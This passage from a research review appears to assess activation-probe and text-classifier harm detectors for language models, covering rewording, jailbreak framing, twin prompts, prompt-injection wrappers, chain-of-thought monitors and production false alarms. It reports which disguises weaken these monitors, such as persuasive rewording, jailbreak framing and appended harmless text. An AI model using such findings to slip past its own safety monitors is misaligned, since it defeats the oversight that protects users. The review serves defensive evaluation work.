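Persuasive rewording lowered Latent Guard's AUROC the most, by 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the model, and more training data didn't fix it. Slang, misspellings and similar surface changes lowered it by about 0.08 with 100 training prompts per class and only 0.02 with 2,000. The logistic-regression probe trained on 2,000 prompts per class had almost no drop in AUROC on the persuasive prompts. Its AUROC on them was 0.11 higher than that of the matching sentence-embedding classifier, and it was higher in all 15 models. This is the clearest case in the study where activations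 at the last user token provided a useful signal that the text-only classifiers did not.

Jailbreak framing was nearly as damaging. The original Latent Guard was close to guessing when the same kind of framing surrounded harmful and harmless requests. Its miss rate on harmful prompts and its false-alarm rate on harmless ones added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, where random guessing gives 1. The models differed mainly in which error the detector made. It missed 80% of the harmful prompts on Qwen3-32B and flagged 79% of the harmless ones on Gemma-3-12B. The sum for Llama Guard 3 was 0.50.

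Probes with more training data had their largest advantage on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. With the threshold set on these prompts alone, the logistic-regression probe at the last user token caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. Its training data included many harmless prompts with alarming wording, which probably helped. But at the same threshold, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak framing.

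The mix of rewordings also affects how detectors compare with the models' own refusals. The median model refused only 4.7% of the persuasive harmful prompts, and most activation-based detectors caught more. It refused 64.8% of the prompts with surface changes, such as misspellings, and most detectors at the last user token caught fewer. A test set with more persuasion and fewer misspellings would make the same detectors look better.

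A text-only classifier can also fail on persuasive rewordings, but for a different reason. Llama Guard 3's AUROC fell by at most 0.03 under any rewording, so it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well. But its threshold was wrong for the new prompts, and it flagged only 11% of the persuasive versions of requests it had flagged in plain form.

### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

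Testing a detector only on reworded prompts is not enough, because a detector that gave every prompt the same score would pass. A second test changes the intent while keeping the topic and phrasing as constant as possible. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 pairs, each with a disguised harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic. He computed a class-mean direction from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, set a threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones, and applied both unchanged to the pairs. The table shows results for his main set of 70 pairs.

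| Model | AUROC, ordinary prompts | AUROC, twins | Harmful twins flagged | Harmless twins flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0% |

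The AUROC range of 0.59 to 0.69 that Mishra and colleagues cite comes from an earlier version of the paper, which reported it for 163 pairs on three models. That version also reported a higher AUROC, 0.66 to 0.82, on 70 pairs where Llama Guard 3 had labelled the harmful half unsafe and the harmless half safe. Selecting pairs with a text classifier apparently made the test easier.

The last two columns suggest that XSTest is a much weaker test of false alarms than its alarming vocabulary makes it seem. On Llama, a threshold that flagged none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts flagged 69 of the 70 harmless twins. XSTest's safe prompts typically use an alarming word about something harmless, while the twins stay on the dangerous topic. A detector that responds to topic could therefore do very well on XSTest and still wrongly flag the twins.

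The probes still often scored the harmful request above its harmless twin, in 58 of 70 pairs on Llama and 65 of 70 on the three best models. AUROC can be low despite this because scores also differ between topics. Suppose one pair scores 9 for the harmful request and 7 for its twin, and a pair on a milder topic scores 5 and 3. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless 7 is above the harmful 5, so AUROC is 0.75 and no single threshold separates the classes. When Schwarz chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and applied it to the rest, the error was still 23% to 33%.

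Fitting a logistic regression to the same ordinary prompts improved the ranking of the twins, raising AUROC by 0.015 to 0.097, to between 0.80 and 0.89. At their old thresholds, the logistic regressions and other fitted classifiers flagged at most 21% of the harmless twins but only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Broader training data may matter more. Schwarz also used about 3,000 hand-labelled requests in 43 categories and weighted the class-mean difference by the covariance, as in the filter direction that Fel and colleagues describe. On three models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the main set without training on twins, and ranked every pair correctly. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate most of these twins, but the simpler readout failed to use it. Because the experiment changed the training data and the readout together, it doesn't show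 how much each contributed.

Word counts did worse than activations on the paired prompts. TF-IDF classifiers trained on the ordinary prompts scored 0.976 to 0.987 there but only 0.535 to 0.567 on the main set of pairs. A class-mean direction in the activations scored 0.70 to 0.86 on the same pairs, so it must use information that word counts miss.

Sadhu and colleagues ran a related test that kept a business scenario fixed and changed the rule it had to follow. For example, a company that keeps personal data for 400 days violates a rule requiring deletion within 90 days. Deleting the rule or replacing it with an unrelated one should change the verdict, but it left the accuracy of every activation probe and text classifier they tested unchanged. The detectors responded to scenarios that sounded like violations. The test covered regulatory compliance rather than harmful prompts, but it shows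 the same difficulty in using the part of the text that determines the label.

### Harmless instructions in an attacker's wrapper

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, built a detector for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The detector measures how far each new piece of text moves the model's activation along a learned direction. In a control experiment on Qwen3-8B, they separated the form of a prompt injection attack from its purpose by putting a harmless instruction inside the wrapper that normally surrounds a malicious one.

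| Text | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted text | −14.5 | 0% |
| Long harmless text without an instruction | −7.3 | 0% |
| Harmless instruction in the wrapper | 8.6 | 98% |
| Malicious instruction in the wrapper | 21.5 | 100% |

The score rises by 36 points from the first row to the last, and 23 of those points appear even when the instruction is harmless. Length explains little of this, since the detector never flagged the long harmless text. The detector mostly responds to the presence of an inserted instruction. This may be useful for detecting prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in a tool's output is suspicious regardless of its content. A harm detector that did the same would falsely flag nearly every harmless request in the same wrapper.

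Wang, Zhang and colleagues then kept the wrapper fixed and varied only the goal. Malicious and harmless goals absent from training still separated with a mean AUROC of 0.97 across the layers they tested. The mean fell to 0.89 when the harmless goals also involved actions with outside effects, such as those an attacker would request. So the activations contain information about harm beyond the wrapper, though the detector's threshold makes little use of it. The control covered only one model and used artificial contexts.

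### What rewriting controls and what it adds

If a detector gives a reworded prompt a lower score than the original, a change in topic or labelling rule can't explain the drop, provided the rewording kept the intent. Switching benchmarks doesn't rule out these explanations, because the new prompts have no original versions to compare with. Rewording has this advantage only when the analysis compares each reworded prompt with its original.

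The overall AUROC that Mishra and colleagues report is less controlled than their measurements for each kind of rewording. Of the 1,712 harmful prompts, 1,412 come from the SORRY-Bench collection, and the set has no harmless prompts with the same surface changes or persuasive arguments. Of the 536 harmless prompts, 236 are Alpaca instructions that Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrote to sound alarming. The harmful and harmless prompts therefore differ partly in source, except for the jailbreak-framed prompts, which all come from WildJailbreak and use the same kind of framing.

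A language model that rewrites prompts can also leave its own traces in them. Early attempts at the alarming prompts packed violent words into every request or changed the request itself, so the researchers limited the number of changes and the length. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked that each pair still made the same harmless request. The researchers discarded rewrites where the first model had refused or hedged, which may have removed the most alarming cases. They read only 10 of the final pairs and found about two weak.

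Twins carry a similar risk. Schwarz trained text-only classifiers on some of the pairs, and they reached an AUROC of 0.865 to 0.955 on others. In a comparison on three models, adding activations didn't measurably improve them. Some of this success is legitimate, because the words have to differ somewhere for the intent to differ. But according to the earlier version of the paper, a model wrote both halves of each pair together in a fixed order, which could give each half a recognisable style. When set to catch 95% of the harmful twins, classifiers trained on those pairs also flagged at least 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, so what they had learned didn't carry over to other harmless prompts. Wrong labels are a less likely problem. In the later version, a separate model agreed with 94.2% of the labels, and dropping the pairs where it disagreed with a label changed AUROC by at most 0.023.

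Karne used language models to write and check versions of each request that differ in explicitness. People confirmed the intent of a sample, but they could not consistently tell the second level of rewriting from the third, and the third-level results are based on only 12 requests that the model answered. Training detectors on such rewrites reduced the gap between explicit and disguised requests but made the detectors perform somewhat worse on harmless text. Because the same process produced the training and test rewrites, part of the improvement could reflect the writing model's style. Testing on rewrites by people or an unrelated model would show how much.

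## What builders of new detectors and production monitors report

Developers of new harm detectors usually report that theirs beat older ones, but this is evidence about benchmark shift only if the tests include whole benchmarks left out of training. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) tests only on new prompts from the training benchmarks. Two other papers hold out whole benchmarks. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) tracks how a harm score changes from layer to layer, and *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tracks how one changes from token to token. Their detectors usually beat the chosen baselines on the held-out benchmarks, but still lose ten or more points on some of them.

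| Detector | What it predicts | What the tests held out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe by Khatri and colleagues | Harmful content | New prompts from the training benchmark |
| HERALD, by Mohammad and Bayazıt | Harmful prompts | Seven whole benchmarks, one of which shares a source with the training data |
| Probe trajectories, by Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Harmful answers | Whole benchmarks in 84 of 112 tests, new prompts in the other 28 |

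### New prompts from the training benchmark

Khatri and colleagues trained probes on last-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on WildJailbreak, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, a collection of conversations between people and language models. They report F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 scores were 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on Aegis. The WildJailbreak score covers only plain prompts. Khatri and colleagues left out the disguised ones, although their paper presents disguised attacks as the main threat.

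On Aegis, the probe beat two much larger text classifiers, WildGuard (81.9%) and Llama Guard 3 (77.3%). But the probe was trained on Aegis's training prompts, which gives it an advantage over any classifier that wasn't. Khatri and colleagues also conclude that harmful and harmless activations are linearly separable. Their probe's success doesn't show this, because the probe is a six-layer neural network that can fit curved boundaries.

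### HERALD's path across the layers

HERALD reads the last token of the prompt at every layer. At each layer $l$ it learns the direction

$$v_l\propto S_l^{-1}(\mu_H^l-\mu_S^l)$$

where $S_l$ describes how activations spread within the two classes. This is the covariance-weighted direction from Fel and colleagues' work, with one important change. There are too few training prompts to estimate $S_l$ reliably, so HERALD replaces it with

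$$(1-\alpha)S_l+\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_l)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the data. The covariance has its full effect when $\alpha$ is near 0 and none when $\alpha=1$, which leaves the class-mean direction. HERALD's geometric bias therefore lies between the full-covariance readout and the class-mean readout. Without the correction, its average F1 on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.3 to 61.3.

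The harm score at each layer is the cosine similarity between the activation and $v_l$. HERALD summarizes these scores with seven statistics. This invented example has six layers and a threshold of 0.15. HERALD sets its real threshold at the 90th percentile of scores in the training data.

| Summary | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, first to last layer | 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.18, 0.30, 0.42 | 0.02, −0.03, 0.04, 0.01, 0.05, 0.03 |
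| Final score | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Average score | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Rise from first to last | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Average change between successive steps | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Share of steps that go up | 1 | 0.4 |
| First layer above the threshold | 4 | None |
| Score at that layer | 0.18 | None |

A small neural network turns the seven summaries into a probability of harm.

The path adds little beyond the final score. HERALD averaged 84.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and 87.8 on OLMo2-7B with the final score alone, compared with 86.3 and 89.3 with all seven summaries. Layer-to-layer changes contributed similarly little in Geometry-Lite. Replacing HERALD's directions with plain class-mean directions lowered performance by only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

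The baselines are also weak. HERALD averaged 77.2 on Llama even with random directions at every layer, close to the 79.0 of one of the two activation-based detectors in the main comparison. A more ordinary probe, logistic regression on the last layer, averaged 83.1 but appears only in an appendix.

Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the path helps with jailbreaks because the model gradually works out a disguised intent. Their measurements fit this poorly. On Llama, jailbreaks first crossed the threshold at layer 7.4 on average, and direct harmful requests at layer 14.2. They explain that early layers mostly reflect the surface of the text, so an early crossing could mean that the direction responds to the style of a jailbreak. If so, harmless requests in the same framing would also cross early.

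The direction may also reflect refusal, because removing it at one middle layer cut Llama's refusal rate on 200 jailbreak prompts from 94.5% to 61.0%. If it does, that would match what Mishra and colleagues found for detectors that read activations just before the answer.

### HERALD on seven other benchmarks

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a mixture of jailbreaks, toxic prompts and harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, then tested it on seven other benchmarks without retraining it. On Llama-3.1-8B, HERALD scored 97.6 on HarmBench and 93.7 on XSTest, but only 69.5 on OpenAI Moderation and 64.9 on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 3 scored 81.5 on OpenAI Moderation and 78.9 on ToxicChat.

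These are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for harmful prompts and the F1 for harmless ones, so they depend on how common harmful prompts are. A detector that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 10% of harmless ones has a macro-F1 of 90 on 500 prompts of each kind, but 71 on 50 harmful and 950 harmless prompts. The large majority of ToxicChat prompts are harmless, which may partly explain the low score on that benchmark.

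The score of 97.6 on HarmBench may be too high. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, and Mohammad and Bayazıt don't explain where they got theirs, so part of the score could come from detecting differences between the prompts' sources rather than harm.

WildJailbreak and the training data are not fully independent, because both draw on the same collection of user conversations. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge this and selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share few phrases with the training set and use different kinds of disguise. On these prompts, HERALD with OLMo2-7B scored 95.7, down from 98.4, and Llama Guard 3 scored 94.8, down from 96.4. HERALD's lead was therefore 0.9 points, not the 2.5 to 3 that Mohammad and Bayazıt claim in the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, HERALD scored 93.1, below Llama Guard 3. They also claim that HERALD beats every guard model on WildJailbreak with all four language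 models, but their results show this only for OLMo2-7B.

### Agreement between data splits

Mohammad and Bayazıt present the stability of HERALD's directions as evidence that the directions capture a real property of harmful prompts. They learned directions from five random 80% samples of the training data, and the average cosine similarity between them was at least 0.97 at every layer they list for all four models.

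This shows that the directions don't depend much on which WildGuardMix prompts are sampled, but not that another benchmark would give the same directions. If every harmful prompt in the training set ended in a full stop, all five samples would contain that shortcut and the directions could all reflect it. Any two random 80% samples also share about 80% of their prompts, which makes agreement more likely. When David and Fomin compared directions from different sources on Gemma-4-12B, the average cosine was only 0.18.

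Two directions can differ and still both classify well, so a better test is to change the training source and measure detection. Mohammad and Bayazıt did this too. Each pair below gives HERALD's F1 on the same test set, first after training on WildGuardMix and then after training on the source in the first column.

| Other training source | Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
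| Aegis | HarmBench | 97.6, 84.9 | 97.9, 85.2 | 97.4, 88.6 |
| Aegis | XSTest | 93.7, 83.8 | 94.9, 84.1 | 95.8, 87.3 |
| HarmBench | Aegis | 84.1, 79.9 | 85.7, 80.4 | 88.7, 85.2 |
| HarmBench | WildGuardMix | 86.3, 80.1 | 86.7, 80.8 | 87.9, 85.9 |

The drops range from 2.0 to 12.7 points, although the paper's text gives 4 to 8. The first figure in each pair is in-distribution only in the last row, though the paper uses that label for every row. In the other rows, both training sources differ from the test benchmark, and training on WildGuardMix gives better results. How well a detector transfers therefore depends heavily on which benchmark it is trained on.

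HERALD beat both activation-based baselines in all 12 comparisons, by about 6 to 8 points. This lead is larger than in the main test and is the best evidence in HERALD's favour. But Mohammad and Bayazıt didn't repeat the test using only the final score or the class-mean direction, so it is unclear whether the path across layers helped HERALD cope with the change of source or whether a simpler version would have done as well.

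### Harm scores during a chain of thought

Chrabąszcz and colleagues track a score over tokens instead of layers. They studied seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They used the prompt and chain of thought to predict whether the answer would be harmful, which is a different task from detecting harmful prompts. They labeled the answers with the WildGuard text classifier.

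At each layer $l$, a small network $\phi_l$ transforms the activation of every token. The probe keeps the highest value reached so far in each coordinate, and combines the layers into a probability:

$$u_t^l=\max_{i\le t}\phi_l(h_i^l),\qquad p_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_l \alpha_l\,(w_l^\top u_t^l+b_l)+c\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the other symbols without a $t$ are weights and offsets that the probe learns. The probability can fall as well as rise because some weights are negative. The static probe uses only the last value, after the chain of thought. The trajectory classifier is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses 55 summaries of the whole sequence, such as its slope, its largest fall and the share of tokens above 0.7.

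Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested probes trained on each of four datasets (WildGuardMix, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat) on all four benchmarks, with all seven models. Of the 112 tests, 84 used a benchmark other than the one the probe was trained on.

| AUROC of the static probe | Tests | Average gain from the trajectory | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | 0.217 | 30 | 0 |
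| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 0.068 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.80 or more | 49 | 0.000 | 17 | 14 |

The trajectory classifier helped most where the static probe did worst. This is partly unavoidable, since a low score leaves more room for improvement. But where the static probe already worked well, the trajectory classifier made no difference on average, and in 14 tests it made results significantly worse. A builder who doesn't know how well a probe will transfer can't know in advance whether the trajectory classifier will help.

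### Whether the trajectory classifier saw the new benchmark

For the 112 tests, Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the trajectory classifier on the training split of the dataset used for the probe and did not refit it on the new benchmark. The next table gives AUROCs for detectors trained on WildGuardMix.

| Model | Static, WildGuardMix | Trajectory, WildGuardMix | Static, Aegis | Trajectory, Aegis |
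|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B-R1-Distill | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.789 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.726 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.956 | 0.968 | 0.720 | 0.786 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.307 | 0.802 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.817 | 0.961 | 0.462 | 0.835 |

The static probe's AUROC on Aegis varied widely between models, while the trajectory classifier's stayed between 0.786 and 0.863. On Gemma-4-12B, the static probe ranked most pairs of harmful and safe examples backwards. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.693, but the trajectory classifier scored higher without using any labels from Aegis. Its AUROC still fell by 0.10 to 0.18 on every model when the benchmark changed.

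An earlier version of the study used a weaker test, in which the classifier trained on two thirds of the evaluation data and was tested on the rest. That version reported an advantage for trajectories across datasets when the method was applied to wrong answers in mathematics. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared for five of the seven models once the classifier could no longer train on the new dataset.

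They also refitted the classifier on Aegis while leaving the probe unchanged, and it then beat the static probe on Aegis with every model. This could adapt a monitor with little retraining, but it requires labelled answers from the new source and no longer tests transfer.

Even without refitting, the trajectory classifier has an advantage in its training data, which is unrelated to the path. The probe was trained on dataset labels, with each prompt and response placed in a fixed template. The trajectory classifier was trained on the models' own chains of thought, with labels for the answers those models gave. In the earlier version, static probes trained on this second kind of data scored 0.957 to 0.971 on WildGuardMix with four of the models, compared with 0.948 to 0.967 for the trajectory classifier with the same four. On familiar prompts, better training data can therefore help about as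 much as the path does. Testing those static probes on Aegis would show whether this is also true when the benchmark changes.

### Baselines and validation scores

A faulty baseline can also make a new method look more useful than it is. Chrabąszcz and colleagues first reported that probes that average over tokens did little better than guessing, and concluded that taking the maximum was essential. The low scores were caused by rounding. These baseline probes compare two numbers in the thousands that differ by about 1, but at that size the number format could only represent values 8 to 16 apart. After the correction, probes that pool over tokens reached an average AUROC of 0.919, and taking the maximum was the best option but not essential. The researchers disclosed the mistake themselves, but a reader of the first version could hardly have noticed it.

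A probe can score well on familiar validation data and still fail on a different benchmark. Among probes for four models that used attention pooling instead of taking the maximum, the one for Qwen3-14B had the lowest validation loss. But its AUROC on Aegis was 0.471, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.725 for the version that takes the maximum.

A good average score can hide poor results on the cases a monitor most needs to catch. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 cases in which the chain of thought looked safe but the answer was harmful. With thresholds that flagged 5% of safe answers, the static probe caught 38.4% of these cases and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

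### Alarms in real traffic

Evidence from companies that run probes on real users' messages could fill a gap in the benchmark studies. Khatri and colleagues write that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) showed that probes can match external classifiers at one fortieth of the cost. Chrabąszcz and colleagues cite the same paper and Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini as evidence that probes can monitor models in real use. These descriptions are second-hand, and matching another classifier at lower cost doesn't show that a probe keeps working when the prompts change.

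Real traffic is a good test of false alarms, because it contains whatever users actually write. If a share $\pi$ of messages is harmful, the share that a detector flags is

$$a=\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

When harm is rare, $a$ is an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate, and a company can measure $a$ without labelling any messages. But a low $a$ doesn't show that the detector catches harm. Measuring recall requires labels for messages that the detector let through. Outsiders usually can't inspect those messages or their labels, so they can't repeat the measurement or check whether the test traffic resembles the training data.

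Public benchmarks can make false alarms look rarer than they will be in use. HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B flagged an average of 1.2% of prompts across seven harmless benchmarks, including code and mathematics problems, none of which it flagged. It flagged 5.3% of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. Suppose a service receives a million messages, 100 of them harmful, and the detector catches 90 of those. At a false-positive rate of 5.3%, it also raises about 53,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 590 is correct. At a rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 12 would be correct.

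Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ widely in recall at a low false-positive rate, as Llorente-Saguer's comparison showed at 1%. AUROC is an even poorer guide to recall at 0.1%, because it averages recall over all false-positive rates, and those from 0 to 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range.

Which detector is better also depends on what happens after an alarm. A company might use a probe that sends 5% of harmless messages to a larger classifier, which clears 95% of them. The final false-positive rate is then 0.25%, and the larger classifier handles about a twentieth of the traffic. This policy needs a probe with high recall at a 5% false-positive rate, while automatic blocking needs high recall at a much lower rate, so the two policies can favour different probes. The second classifier can't recover harmful messages the probe missed. If each catches 90% of the harmful messages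 it receives, together they catch 81%.

Long conversations require an even stricter threshold because false flags accumulate. If a detector has an independent 0.1% chance of falsely flagging each message, it will falsely flag about 9.5% of harmless 100-message conversations. A detector that reads only the last token can also miss harm in long prompts. When Mohammad and Bayazıt added 200 tokens of harmless text to the end of jailbreak prompts, HERALD's F1 fell from 86.3 to 81.5. When they used the highest score from any layer, F1 fell less, from 85.9 to 83.8, but performance on ordinary prompts was slightly worse.
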